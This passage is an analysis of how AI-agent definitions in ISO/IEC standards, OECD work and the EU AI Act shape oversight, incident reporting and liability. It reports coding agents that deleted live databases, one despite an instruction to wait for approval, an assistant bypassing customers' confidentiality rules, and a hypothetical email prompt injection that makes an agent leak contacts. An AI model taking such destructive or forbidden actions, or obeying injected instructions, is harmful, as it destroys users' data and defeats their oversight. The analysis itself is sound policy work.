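| Texas HB 149 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Probably not |

A note to the ISO/IEC standard's definition says that an AI system "can" use AI techniques to build a model but does not require it to, even though the definition was surely not meant to include every payment script.

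Companies should also be careful about using the standard to interpret the Act. ISO/IEC defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises, and a premise can be a rule. By that definition, the invoice workflow infers that it should pay a €3,000 bill. Recital 12 of the Act suggests that this would not count as inference, because it excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

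### An agent without any AI

The same standard defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals. The phrase "its goals" presumably includes goals that people have set, because the standard's introduction disclaims any intention to anthropomorphise AI systems. A thermostat could therefore meet the definition even if it has no goals of its own, since it senses the temperature and switches on the boiler to reach the temperature someone has set.

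A fixed workflow that detects a new application and emails the applicant also fits the ISO/IEC standard's definition of an AI agent. The definition requires an agent to be an "automated entity", not an AI system, and the standard calls something automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. The workflow can therefore be an AI agent under the standard without being an AI system under the EU AI Act.

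This breadth comes from an older academic tradition. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the OECD's work on agents draws on Russell and Norvig's textbook, which describes agents as things that perceive and act in an environment. That description suits a course that covers everything from simple controllers to robots, but today people usually mean by "agent" software in which a language model chooses the steps. *Agentic AI*, a technical specification from oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, starts with the ISO/IEC definition and then narrows it by describing systems that use large general-purpose models to break a problem into steps.

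The difference could matter in a contract. Suppose an employer's agreement with its HR software vendor forbids "AI agents, as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" from contacting applicants without approval. The employer probably wants to restrict the hiring assistant, but read literally, the clause also requires approval for the automatic "thank you" email.

The revisions under way may not change this. A draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), completed its enquiry stage in November 2025 and is forecast for publication in March 2027. A second amendment, whose title doesn't give its subject, is at an earlier stage. It has been a European project since October 2025, according to *Information technology*, an entry from the German standards body DIN.

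In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agent systems, which it described as capable of taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems or environments. This description is closer to current usage and emphasizes action, but what it covers still depends largely on the meaning of "autonomous".

### The OECD's work on agents

According to its abstract, the OECD's February 2026 working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* identifies the features that existing definitions of agents mention most often and maps them to the elements of the 2023 definition.

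According to PPC Land, all 18 sources that the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Autonomy is also common. Influence on the environment and adaptiveness appear often, while inference is often only implicit. Only four sources mention data or input.

Definitions of agents centre on autonomy and mostly leave inference implicit, whereas the legal definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) depends on inference. The mapping supports the European Commission's view that the existing definition covers agents, but it also confirms that no element of the definition is specific to them.

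The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of the paper, comes closer to identifying what is specific to agents. It describes them as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, "using tools as needed" to achieve goals and adapting as circumstances change. The words "as needed" imply that the agent chooses when to use a tool. The invoice agent looks up a purchase order if the amount seems wrong, whereas a fixed workflow looks it up wherever its author put that step in the sequence.

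The OECD uses "agentic AI" to mean several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision. Vendor A's hiring assistant on its own is an AI agent in the OECD's terms. Together with company D's background-check agent, it might count as agentic AI, although there are only two agents and they have just one short exchange.

Many people use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, and California's failed SB 1106 would have applied the label "agentic artificial intelligence" to a single system. A law that borrowed the OECD's narrower meaning of "agentic AI" could leave out a single agent, even one with access to a company's bank account. *Mind The Gap* compares eleven legal and policy frameworks, including the OECD's recommendation, and warns of this kind of result. It argues that badly drawn definitions create safe harbours for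 the design choices that determine whether an agent causes harm.

The OECD suggests that future policy distinguish systems by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of operation and scale of impact. PPC Land reports that the paper also mentions access to tools, which may be the most informative of these criteria for agents inside ordinary software. If an update lets an office agent send payments as well as read invoices, its field stays the same, and perhaps its autonomy does too, but it could do much more damage.

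### What levels of automation measure

Both organisations have also tried to grade systems by how much they do without human involvement. The scale in ISO/IEC 22989 runs from level 0, where an operator fully controls the system, through assistance, partial, conditional and high automation, to full automation at level 5. Autonomy is above level 5, and the standard treats it as a different kind of thing from automation.

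According to PPC Land, the OECD paper describes four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement.

Neither scale was designed to sort agents from scripts, and the placements below are approximate.

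| Example | ISO/IEC level | OECD level | Who chose the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring assistant that only shows a ranking | 1 (assistance) | No action | Mostly the vendor |
| System assistant set to "ask every time" | 2 (partial) | Low | The model |
| Fixed workflow whose email a manager can cancel during a delay | 3 (conditional) | Medium | A person |
| Rule-only workflow, for the invoices it pays itself | 5 (full) | High | A person |
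| Invoice agent that needs no approval | 5 (full) | High | The model |

The last two rows score the same on both scales, although only the invoice agent can take a step that nobody wrote in advance. The scales measure how much a person is involved while the software runs, which helps in deciding where to put an approval button but not in deciding whether the software is an agent.

The OECD paper separates autonomy from agency. According to PPC Land, autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, and agency involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. This definition of agency is too demanding for most office agents. The hiring assistant, for example, pursues a goal the employer gave it but chooses how to reach it, which falls somewhere between autonomy and agency.

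ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy is even stricter. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. An agent that pays a thousand suppliers overnight but can't change either is only automated. The AI Act requires much less autonomy, and a spam filter has enough. EU machinery law uses the word differently again. The research institute bidt explains that mobile machinery has an autonomous mode if its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. A vendor that describes its agent as "not autonomous" could therefore be right under the ISO/IEC standard but wrong under the AI Act.

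Nannini and colleagues dismiss autonomy in the ISO/IEC sense as "the domain of science fiction" and equate full autonomy with level 5. This dismissal is too quick, because they themselves describe agents that drift into work outside their documented purpose. Schnurr gives a similar example of an agent that starts ranking applicants while clearing an inbox. Such an agent has arguably changed its domain of use without being told to, even though it has not rewritten its ultimate goal.

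### Producers, providers and two kinds of deployer

In ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard on how an organisation manages its AI, ISO/IEC (2023) requires the organisation to determine its roles in relation to each AI system. The possible roles, which ISO/IEC 22989 describes in more detail, include:

- providers, who offer AI platforms, products or services
- producers, such as developers, designers and testers
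- customers, including users
- partners, such as system integrators and data suppliers
- subjects, such as the people whose data a system processes

A company can have several of these roles at once, as it can under the EU Act. But the Act's roles carry legal duties, while the standard's roles help an organisation decide which controls apply to it.

The EU Act and ISO/IEC use the word "deployer" differently. In the Act, a deployer is roughly the business that uses a system, while ISO/IEC lists "AI deployers" among the producers, alongside developers and testers. Advisera's *AI roles according to ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act*, a guide from a compliance consultancy, therefore matches the EU's deployer with the standard's customer or user, and finds no direct EU equivalent for producers or partners.

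The table applies both sets of roles to vendor A's hiring assistant, which runs on company B's model and books interviews through company C's calendar connector.

| Party | ISO/IEC 22989 and 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, the assistant's vendor | Provider and producer | Provider |
| The employer | Customer; perhaps also a producer if it sets up the system | Deployer |
| B, the model's developer | Producer, and probably platform provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
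| C, the connector's maker | Possibly a partner | Neither provider nor deployer; a supplier if A builds the connector into a high-risk system |
| An applicant | Subject, and perhaps a user | Neither provider nor deployer |

Suppose A's contract makes "the deployer" responsible for testing the assistant before it goes live. A lawyer who knows the Act would take that to mean the employer, but an engineer who knows ISO/IEC 42001 might take it to mean whoever installs and configures the software, which could be A's own staff. Naming the responsible company in the contract would avoid this ambiguity.

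"User" is just as ambiguous. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which collects terms from the Act and the standards, quotes another ISO/IEC document that defines an AI user as any individual or group that interacts with a system. By that definition, someone who has a phone assistant order groceries is a user, although that person has no role under the Act. An applicant who answers the hiring assistant's questions in a chat is also a user, so an employer's promise to "train all AI users" would cover applicants, whom the employer presumably did not have in mind.

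C is hard to place under either scheme. It makes the connector that lets someone else's AI system work with a calendar, so "partner" is the closest role, but C may never have dealt with A. The connector itself is easier to classify. ISO/IEC defines an AI component as a "functional element that constructs an AI system" and doesn't require it to contain a model. The connector plausibly qualifies when A supplies it as part of the assistant, even though it is not an AI system on its own.

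ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation more freedom than the Act does to decide what is covered. The organisation sets the scope of its own management system, provided that it considers certain matters and documents the result. A could perhaps obtain certification for a management system that covers the assistant but not a connector added later. An employer that sees the certificate should ask what the scope was.

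### How a standard can settle what the Act leaves open

European harmonised standards have much more legal weight. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing them for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives high-risk systems that comply with it a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that they meet the Act's requirements as far as the standard covers them.

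Article 14, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how many of an agent's actions a person must be able to stop or review. If a cited standard does, most vendors will follow it. Vendors that choose another method will have to prove that it is good enough.

The presumption does not extend to definitions. A standard cannot decide whether a workflow is an AI system, or whether an office agent is high-risk, because those questions must be settled before the requirements it covers apply. Following a standard creates no presumption for a phone assistant that isn't high-risk. A European standard also creates no presumption under the Act without a reference in the Official Journal. This condition applies to BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of the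 European version of ISO/IEC 22989.

The standards are late. Nannini and colleagues reported that by early 2026 only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The main drafts on risk management, oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and bias had not reached that stage. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, and they aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. If they meet that target, vendors of hiring assistants will have roughly a year, minus the time the Commission takes to cite the standards, to apply them before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

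### Will the standards deal with agents?

Like the Act, the drafts do not treat agents as a category with its own rules. Most of the drafts' text was still confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, but some of the topics they cover are public. The risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is in operation. Another draft deals with logs, transparency and human oversight, all of which are harder to provide when software takes many steps between human checks. The cybersecurity draft covers, among other things, where in a system to enforce limits on an agent's permissions. CEN and CENELEC have publicly acknowledged that agents create distinct compliance problems.

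The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, concluded in a 2025 report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues, who quote the report, also provide some evidence for this conclusion. Security researchers have classified the main attacks on agents, but they published this work after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard, and the working documents did not yet reflect it.

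They also offer a partial reply, arguing that the Act's requirements are fixed and that a standard putting them into practice must address whatever they imply for agents. For example, a cybersecurity standard for a system that can use tools must address the privileges those tools give it.

This account describes well what an adequate standard would contain, but it cannot show that the drafts are adequate, which The Future Society doubts. The drafters might write one oversight clause for all high-risk systems and require only that a person can stop the system at any time. That could be enough for a tool that scores CVs, since a recruiter can ignore the scores. But a hiring assistant may already have emailed twenty rejections by the time someone stops it.

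A vague standard would be worse here than no standard, because A could comply with the clause, claim the presumption and leave the regulator to argue that the clause does not cover what agents do. If there were no standard, A would have to persuade the regulator that its oversight measures suit an agent. The Future Society claims only that the standards will not "fully" address the risks, which is plausible for any first edition. How much that matters depends on whether the published texts have specific requirements for software that acts between human checks, and the public descriptions of the drafts are too general to show this.

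## What oversight of autonomous behaviour is lost when a definition does not fit?

Six sets of duties in the EU AI Act help people notice, stop or explain what an AI system does, and they apply almost only to high-risk systems. From December 2027 they will cover a new hiring assistant that rejects applicants unfairly, but not an office agent that wrecks a customer database if the agent's vendor has properly excluded high-risk uses. Even for a high-risk agent, several of the duties may fail if the customer doesn't know that an update has added it.

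### Six duties and who performs them

| Duty | Who acts for a high-risk agent | If the agent is not high-risk | If the deployer does not know it is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The provider builds in controls; the deployer assigns trained people | Nobody has to | The controls exist, but nobody uses them |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The provider builds in logging; each company keeps the logs it controls | Nobody has to | The deployer may delete its share |
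| Registration (Article 49) | The provider, and deployers that are public authorities | Only a provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption | The provider's entry exists, but the deployer has no reason to look |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The provider | Nobody has to | The provider hears nothing from the deployer |
| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | The provider, after its own discovery or a deployer's warning | Nobody has to report on the system | The provider must discover the incident itself |
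| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The deployer, when an affected person asks | The Act gives no such right | The person does not learn that there is anything to ask |

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can follow what it does, interpret its output, override it and halt it "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues find the deployer's duties weaker because, in their reading, a deployer need not put in place the oversight measures the provider has specified. It must still assign oversight to competent people with enough training and authority.

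That reading seems too pessimistic about simple oversight measures. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* requires deployers to take technical and organisational steps to follow the instructions for use. If vendor A's instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection by its hiring assistant, an employer that turns off that approval step is not following them. Gardhouse and colleagues have a stronger argument where oversight needs complex mechanisms that an instruction manual can only describe in general terms.

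Logs matter more for an agent than for a tool that produces one score, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Vendor E's office agent may well keep a history too, but E can decide how detailed it is and when to erase it.

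The public can learn from registration that a product exists, but mostly not who uses it. Vendor A must enter its assistant in an EU database, but a private employer using it does not have to register. Public authorities must register their use. If a town hall finds that the hiring tool it wants is missing from the database, it may not use the tool.

Now suppose A switches the assistant on overnight and the employer doesn't notice. A still has to keep its logs and monitor the product. But no recruiter watches the assistant, and nobody tells the applicants about it, so they have no reason to ask for an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but it can't do this for an agent it doesn't know about. A's monitoring also suffers because it lacks information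 only the customer could provide, such as a recruiter's remark that the rankings look odd.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 is the main way for a public authority to learn that a high-risk system has caused harm. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
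- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

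The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds that a deployer should warn the provider within 24 hours of identifying an incident. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. If A's assistant did this, the employer would warn A, A would report to the authority, and the authority would inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

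The draft is less helpful for agents that damage data. It lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, which describes many agent accidents. But it measures harm to property partly by whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price, and a company's customer database usually has no purchase price. The draft mentions the loss of essential records only as a sign that disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible. It also counts infringements of fundamental rights only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale.

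Another reporting duty applies whatever the agent is for. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the provider first has to hear about the incident and connect it to the model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this connection is hard to make when a model, outside tools and a customer's settings cause the harm together.

### A deleted database

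In the EU Act's terms, Replit would be the provider of the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025, and Lemkin's company would be the deployer. Both companies are American. None of the US AI laws described earlier required either of them to report the deletion to a regulator, and the public learned of it because Lemkin chose to describe it.

A company in Berlin with the same agent would have been in much the same position under the AI Act. The high-risk duties had not started, and they would not have applied anyway because writing software is not a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues list only disclosure rules and, for some code, product security law as the main rules that apply to coding agents. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, just after the incident. The Berlin company might still have had to notify a data protection authority, because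 the database held personal data and EU law can treat the destruction of such data as a breach, whether or not AI caused it.

The missing duties might not have saved the database. The agent had already acted despite an instruction to wait for approval. A stop button helps only if someone has time to press it, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped another company's database in nine seconds. A technical block on deletion would have helped in both cases, and Article 14 could be read to require one from the provider of a high-risk system. Logs and an incident report would have come too late for Lemkin, though they might have warned Replit's other customers.

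Mallett also wrongly names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, a separate product that can run on several companies' models. A customer who wants to report an accident could easily make the same mistake.

### Confidential emails

An incident in Microsoft's office software in early 2026 shows who hears about a failure when no AI law requires a report. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Excel. Customers can label emails as confidential and set rules that keep the assistant from using them. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that a bug let the assistant summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite those rules. The assistant only read and summarised, so it was not an agent acting on its own, but it bypassed a limit that customers had set, and an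 agent's accident can begin the same way.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers report the problem | Microsoft |
| Early February | Microsoft acknowledges it in a notice and starts to roll out a fix | Customers' administrators |
| 18 February | The news site Bleeping Computer publishes the story | The public |

According to Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, Britain's National Health Service reposted Microsoft's notice about the bug on its support portal. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug allowed access to confidential customer data* (2026) noted that Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were affected. The people whose details appeared in the emails had no right under the AI Act to be told about the bug.

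The customers had set the rules to keep the text away from the AI, regardless of who was asking, but CPO Magazine reported that Microsoft considered the error a "non-issue". Microsoft's view has some merit, since people normally write their own sent and draft emails, and many of the summaries probably contained only what users had written themselves. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the folders presumably also contained other people's messages, in the threads below the replies.

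Article 73 did not apply, because the high-risk duties had not started and a general office assistant might never count as high-risk. If it had applied and the bug had been a serious incident, Microsoft would have had to inform an authority by 5 February, 15 days after the first reports and almost two weeks before the press coverage. It might also have had to tell the authority before changing the software's configuration, because a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the evidence before telling the authorities.

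Outsiders can't judge whether the bug was serious enough. Under the Commission's draft, an infringement of people's rights must be on a large scale, and only Microsoft knows the bug's scale. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the bug, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), but the monitor relies on news reports, so it can't include incidents that nobody has made public.

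### What outsiders can see

Vendors can disclose more than the law requires. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents to find out how much their vendors disclose. It selected the agents from 95 candidates that AI search tools had suggested. To be included, an agent had to act with little supervision, pursue high-level goals, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, need no software engineering to set up, and either attract substantial public interest or come from a large or prominent developer.

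The final 30 agents were 12 chat applications, 5 browser or device agents and 13 business platforms. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each from public information as of 31 December 2025, without testing the agents.

| What the public information shows | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |
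| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |

Limits on autonomy vary by type of product. Three coding agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents ask only before risky steps such as payments. Business platforms often involve people closely while a customer designs an agent, but hardly at all once it runs. Six of the 30 can then respond to an event, such as a new email, with no human involvement in the task.

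Breeze, the agent builder in HubSpot's customer management software, requires approval by default. But agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop these agents. HubSpot had an outside firm test Breeze's security but published neither the method nor the results.

Business platforms disclosed the least, with information missing for 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat applications. They are also the kind of agent most likely to reach employers through software they already have.

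These figures measure disclosure, not safety, because a vendor may test carefully and keep the results private. Only four companies commented substantively when the researchers asked them to check their entries. The index also excludes agents built for one field, so it provides little information about dedicated hiring assistants, which will have to meet the high-risk duties. Two of the researchers received stipends from the MATS research programme, which is not an agent vendor.

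It is harder to find out whether organisations know which agents they are running. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A company that didn't know its HR software contained an agent would presumably have answered no. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such industry estimates are prone to conflicts of interest.

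Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits if customers worry about them. One can't calculate a rate from the count without knowing how many agents were in use, but the count does suggest that Lemkin's experience was not isolated.

Organisations that know about a built-in feature can act on it. TechBriefly reports that the European Parliament's IT department blocked the built-in AI features on staff work devices because of concerns about data.

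### Is the product the wrong thing to regulate?

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute gaps like these to the Act's assumption that a system has clear boundaries and stable risks when it is sold. An agent's risks also depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it is given after the sale. When a customer gives vendor E's agent access to the payment system, the agent becomes more dangerous, but the duties under the Act stay the same because the agent's intended purpose has not changed.

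Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which different parties control the model, the agent, the tools and the settings, so nobody has a complete view of the risks. As a first step, they suggest bringing the information that companies already report together in the AI Office or another central body.

Noam Kolt is a senior author of both their paper and the AI Agent Index, so the evidence for this is not entirely independent. The two incidents support the first argument better than the second. Replit supplied the agent and ran the platform, while Microsoft supplied the assistant, the mail program and the confidentiality controls. The number of companies involved did not keep a regulator uninformed in either case. The many-hands problem is more serious for A's hiring assistant, which combines products from four companies.

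Most embedded agents arguably do low-stakes work and need none of these duties. In the classification by Nannini and colleagues, agents for customer service, programming, sales and research mostly trigger disclosure, data protection and other general rules. If an agent files meeting notes in the wrong folder, the user can simply move them back, without a trained overseer. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that oversight can be expensive and can defeat the purpose of having an agent.

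Too many reports could also make authorities less effective. The Commission's draft gives this as a reason to read the definition of "serious incident" narrowly, since a broader reading would bring authorities many reports that require no action.

This is a good argument against applying all six duties to every agent. It is a much weaker defence of the Act's present boundary, because the Act classifies systems by field rather than by how much damage they can do. Lemkin's agent destroyed a live database while doing work that the Act does not treat as high-risk. The stakes depended on its access to important data, and a customer can grant such access long after the sale.

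The duties also differ greatly in how much work they require. A conformity assessment would be excessive for an agent that files notes, but a stop button would be reasonable, and 20 of the 30 agents in the index already have a documented way to pause or stop them. Keeping a record of deletions also takes little work, and it would help the owner of the notes as much as any regulator.

### Definitions, dates and enforcement

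Only some of the missing oversight will appear when the postponed duties start. One way to tell which is to imagine the same thing happening in the EU in January 2028.

| Gap | Main cause | Does it remain in January 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| A connector that lets an agent delete appointments needs no logs of its own | Definition of an AI system | Yes, unless it counts as part of a high-risk system |
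| An office agent that deletes records needs no overseer and no incident reports | Definition of a high-risk system | Yes, if its vendor has excluded high-risk uses |
| An employer has an agent it never chose to use | Definition of a deployer | Yes, unless guidance or a court settles the point |
| A newly sold hiring assistant needs no trained overseer | Postponed date | No |
| A hiring assistant from before the cut-off needs none either | Exemption for older systems | Yes, until its design changes significantly |
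| An authority receives an incident report but cannot investigate it properly | Weak enforcement | Depends on staff and budgets |

By this test, the definition causes the gap in the Replit case. A coding agent sold only for programming would still not be high-risk in 2028, so its provider would have no duty under Article 73 to report the deletion, however well staffed the authorities were. The Copilot case is less certain. Microsoft would still have no duty to report the bug if it consistently excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. Otherwise, it would have to decide whether the bug had infringed people's rights on a large scale.

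The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, 16 months before deployers of hiring tools have to warn providers about incidents. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report yet, because the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk do not apply until December 2027. That argument is probably right, but the mismatch in dates could confuse a company that looks up only one of the two articles.

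Weak enforcement could also reduce oversight of the agents that the definitions do cover. The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on incident reports, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In mid-2026, Gardhouse and colleagues could still cite only that draft. They report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models mainly for the risks of autonomous action, employs 30 people for that narrower task.

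Gardhouse and colleagues also note that the Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident but does not specifically require it to report the results. An authority can demand documents and, in some circumstances, source code, but it needs people who can read an agent's logs. Gardhouse and colleagues list salaries of $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical staff at the AI Office, well below the $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute.

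## Which laws apply whether or not the software counts as AI?

The companies behind an agent have to obey laws on defective products, personal data, cybersecurity, consumer protection and computer access, even if no AI law treats the agent as high-risk. Several of these laws also cover the connector and the fixed workflow, which contain no AI. These laws fill some of the gaps in the AI Act, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

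Neely (2026), who advises companies on technology governance, argued in *AI agents* that most harms now coming from agents "already sit inside law we have". Neely added that whether this law works well enough in practice is still an open question. The answer depends heavily on who was harmed and what they lost.

### Deleted photos and surplus light bulbs

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers defective products that injure a person or damage property. The directive expressly defines software as a product, including, according to its preamble, software supplied by subscription. It applies whether or not the software infers anything. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

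The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, considering, among other things, its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of products connected to it. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. California's position under AB 316 is similar. The court must presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

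Suppose a phone's owner asks the system assistant to free up some space, and it deletes the only copies of the family photos. Under the directive, the destruction of data counts as damage unless the owner used the data for professional purposes, so the owner can claim against the assistant's maker. If a defective connector caused the deletion and the assistant's maker had built it in, the connector's maker may be liable too.

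An owner who receives 100 light bulbs instead of 10 has lost only money, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It also does not cover discrimination by itself, so an applicant whom a hiring assistant rejects unfairly has no claim under it. Companies cannot claim at all, so a Berlin company whose coding agent wiped its customer database, as Replit's agent did to Lemkin's, would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The Commission proposed another directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

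Manufacturers are liable for defects that their updates introduce. It is less clear which rules apply if software sold in 2025 gains an agent in 2027. If the update substantially modifies the product, there is a good argument that the result is a new product under the revised directive. Otherwise the claimant may have to use the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

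### Personal data

The GDPR applies when a company processes personal data by automated means, so it covers a rule-only workflow that emails applicants as well as an agent that ranks them. It distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to process the data, from processors, who handle data on a controller's behalf. An employer that uses vendor A's hiring assistant is normally the controller, and A is its processor. If A also uses the applicants' CVs to improve its own products, it is probably a controller for that use.

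These roles help with two problems that the AI Act leaves open. The first is an agent that the employer did not choose to turn on. A processor may act only on the controller's instructions, and a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller. If A switches the assistant on overnight and it starts rejecting applicants, A may therefore have a controller's duties for those rejections. A would probably reply that the employer agreed to new features when it subscribed, and the outcome would depend on how specific that agreement was.

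The other problem arises when an agent picks its own tools. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation, general or specific, before it brings in another processor, and it needs a contract with that processor. If A's assistant sends applicants' records to a checking service it found in an open directory, A may well be in breach. Unlike the AI Act's duty to have agreements with suppliers, this rule also applies to an office agent that summarises a company's customer emails.

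Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is online recruitment without human intervention. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article to make clearer when companies may use such decisions.

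A decision can be "solely" automated even when a recruiter is involved somewhere in the process, as one nearly always is. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. In the earlier example of 200 ranked applications, Article 22 therefore very probably applies to the 180 that the recruiter never read, but the argument is much weaker for the 15 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read properly before rejecting them.

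Most of what office agents do involves no such decision. The shop's customer who lost her warranty history when an agent merged two records can use the GDPR to see her data and have it corrected. The loss may also be a personal data breach, which the shop must report to the data protection authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the shop has to tell the customer only if the risk to her is high. A lost warranty history may not qualify, so she may not learn of the error until she needs a repair.

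The GDPR does not apply to a private person's purely personal or household activity, such as having a phone assistant sort family contacts, but it still applies to the companies that provide the means of processing. It gives the invoice agent's owner little help if the agent overpays a supplier, because overpayment is not a data protection problem.

### Security

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Operating systems and browsers are on its list of important products, which face stricter assessment. A plugin sold separately is a product too, as is a connector that customers install. The act's duties start in stages:

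- since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including for products already on the market
- from 11 December 2027, new products must meet the act's full security requirements

Before selling a product, a manufacturer will have to assess its cybersecurity risks, give it secure default settings and protect it against unauthorised access. The product must also record relevant internal activity, including access and changes to data, though users can opt out. For a system assistant that isn't high-risk, this recording requirement is the closest equivalent in EU law to the AI Act's logging duty.

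The Cyber Resilience Act may not apply to hiring assistants that customers use only through a browser, because such software is generally a service and not a product. The Act does cover a manufacturer's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, as a phone app may need its maker's servers. Vendor A could therefore have duties under the Act for its phone app but not for the web version of the same assistant.

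The act also protects against security failures. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an office agent that reads it forwards the company's contact list. If attackers are exploiting this weakness, the agent's manufacturer has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. A bug like the one that exposed confidential emails to Microsoft's Copilot might also count as a severe incident if it happened today. But if the agent forwards the list because it misunderstood its user, there was no attack, and the manufacturer could reasonably say that it has nothing to report.

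### Regulators without an AI act

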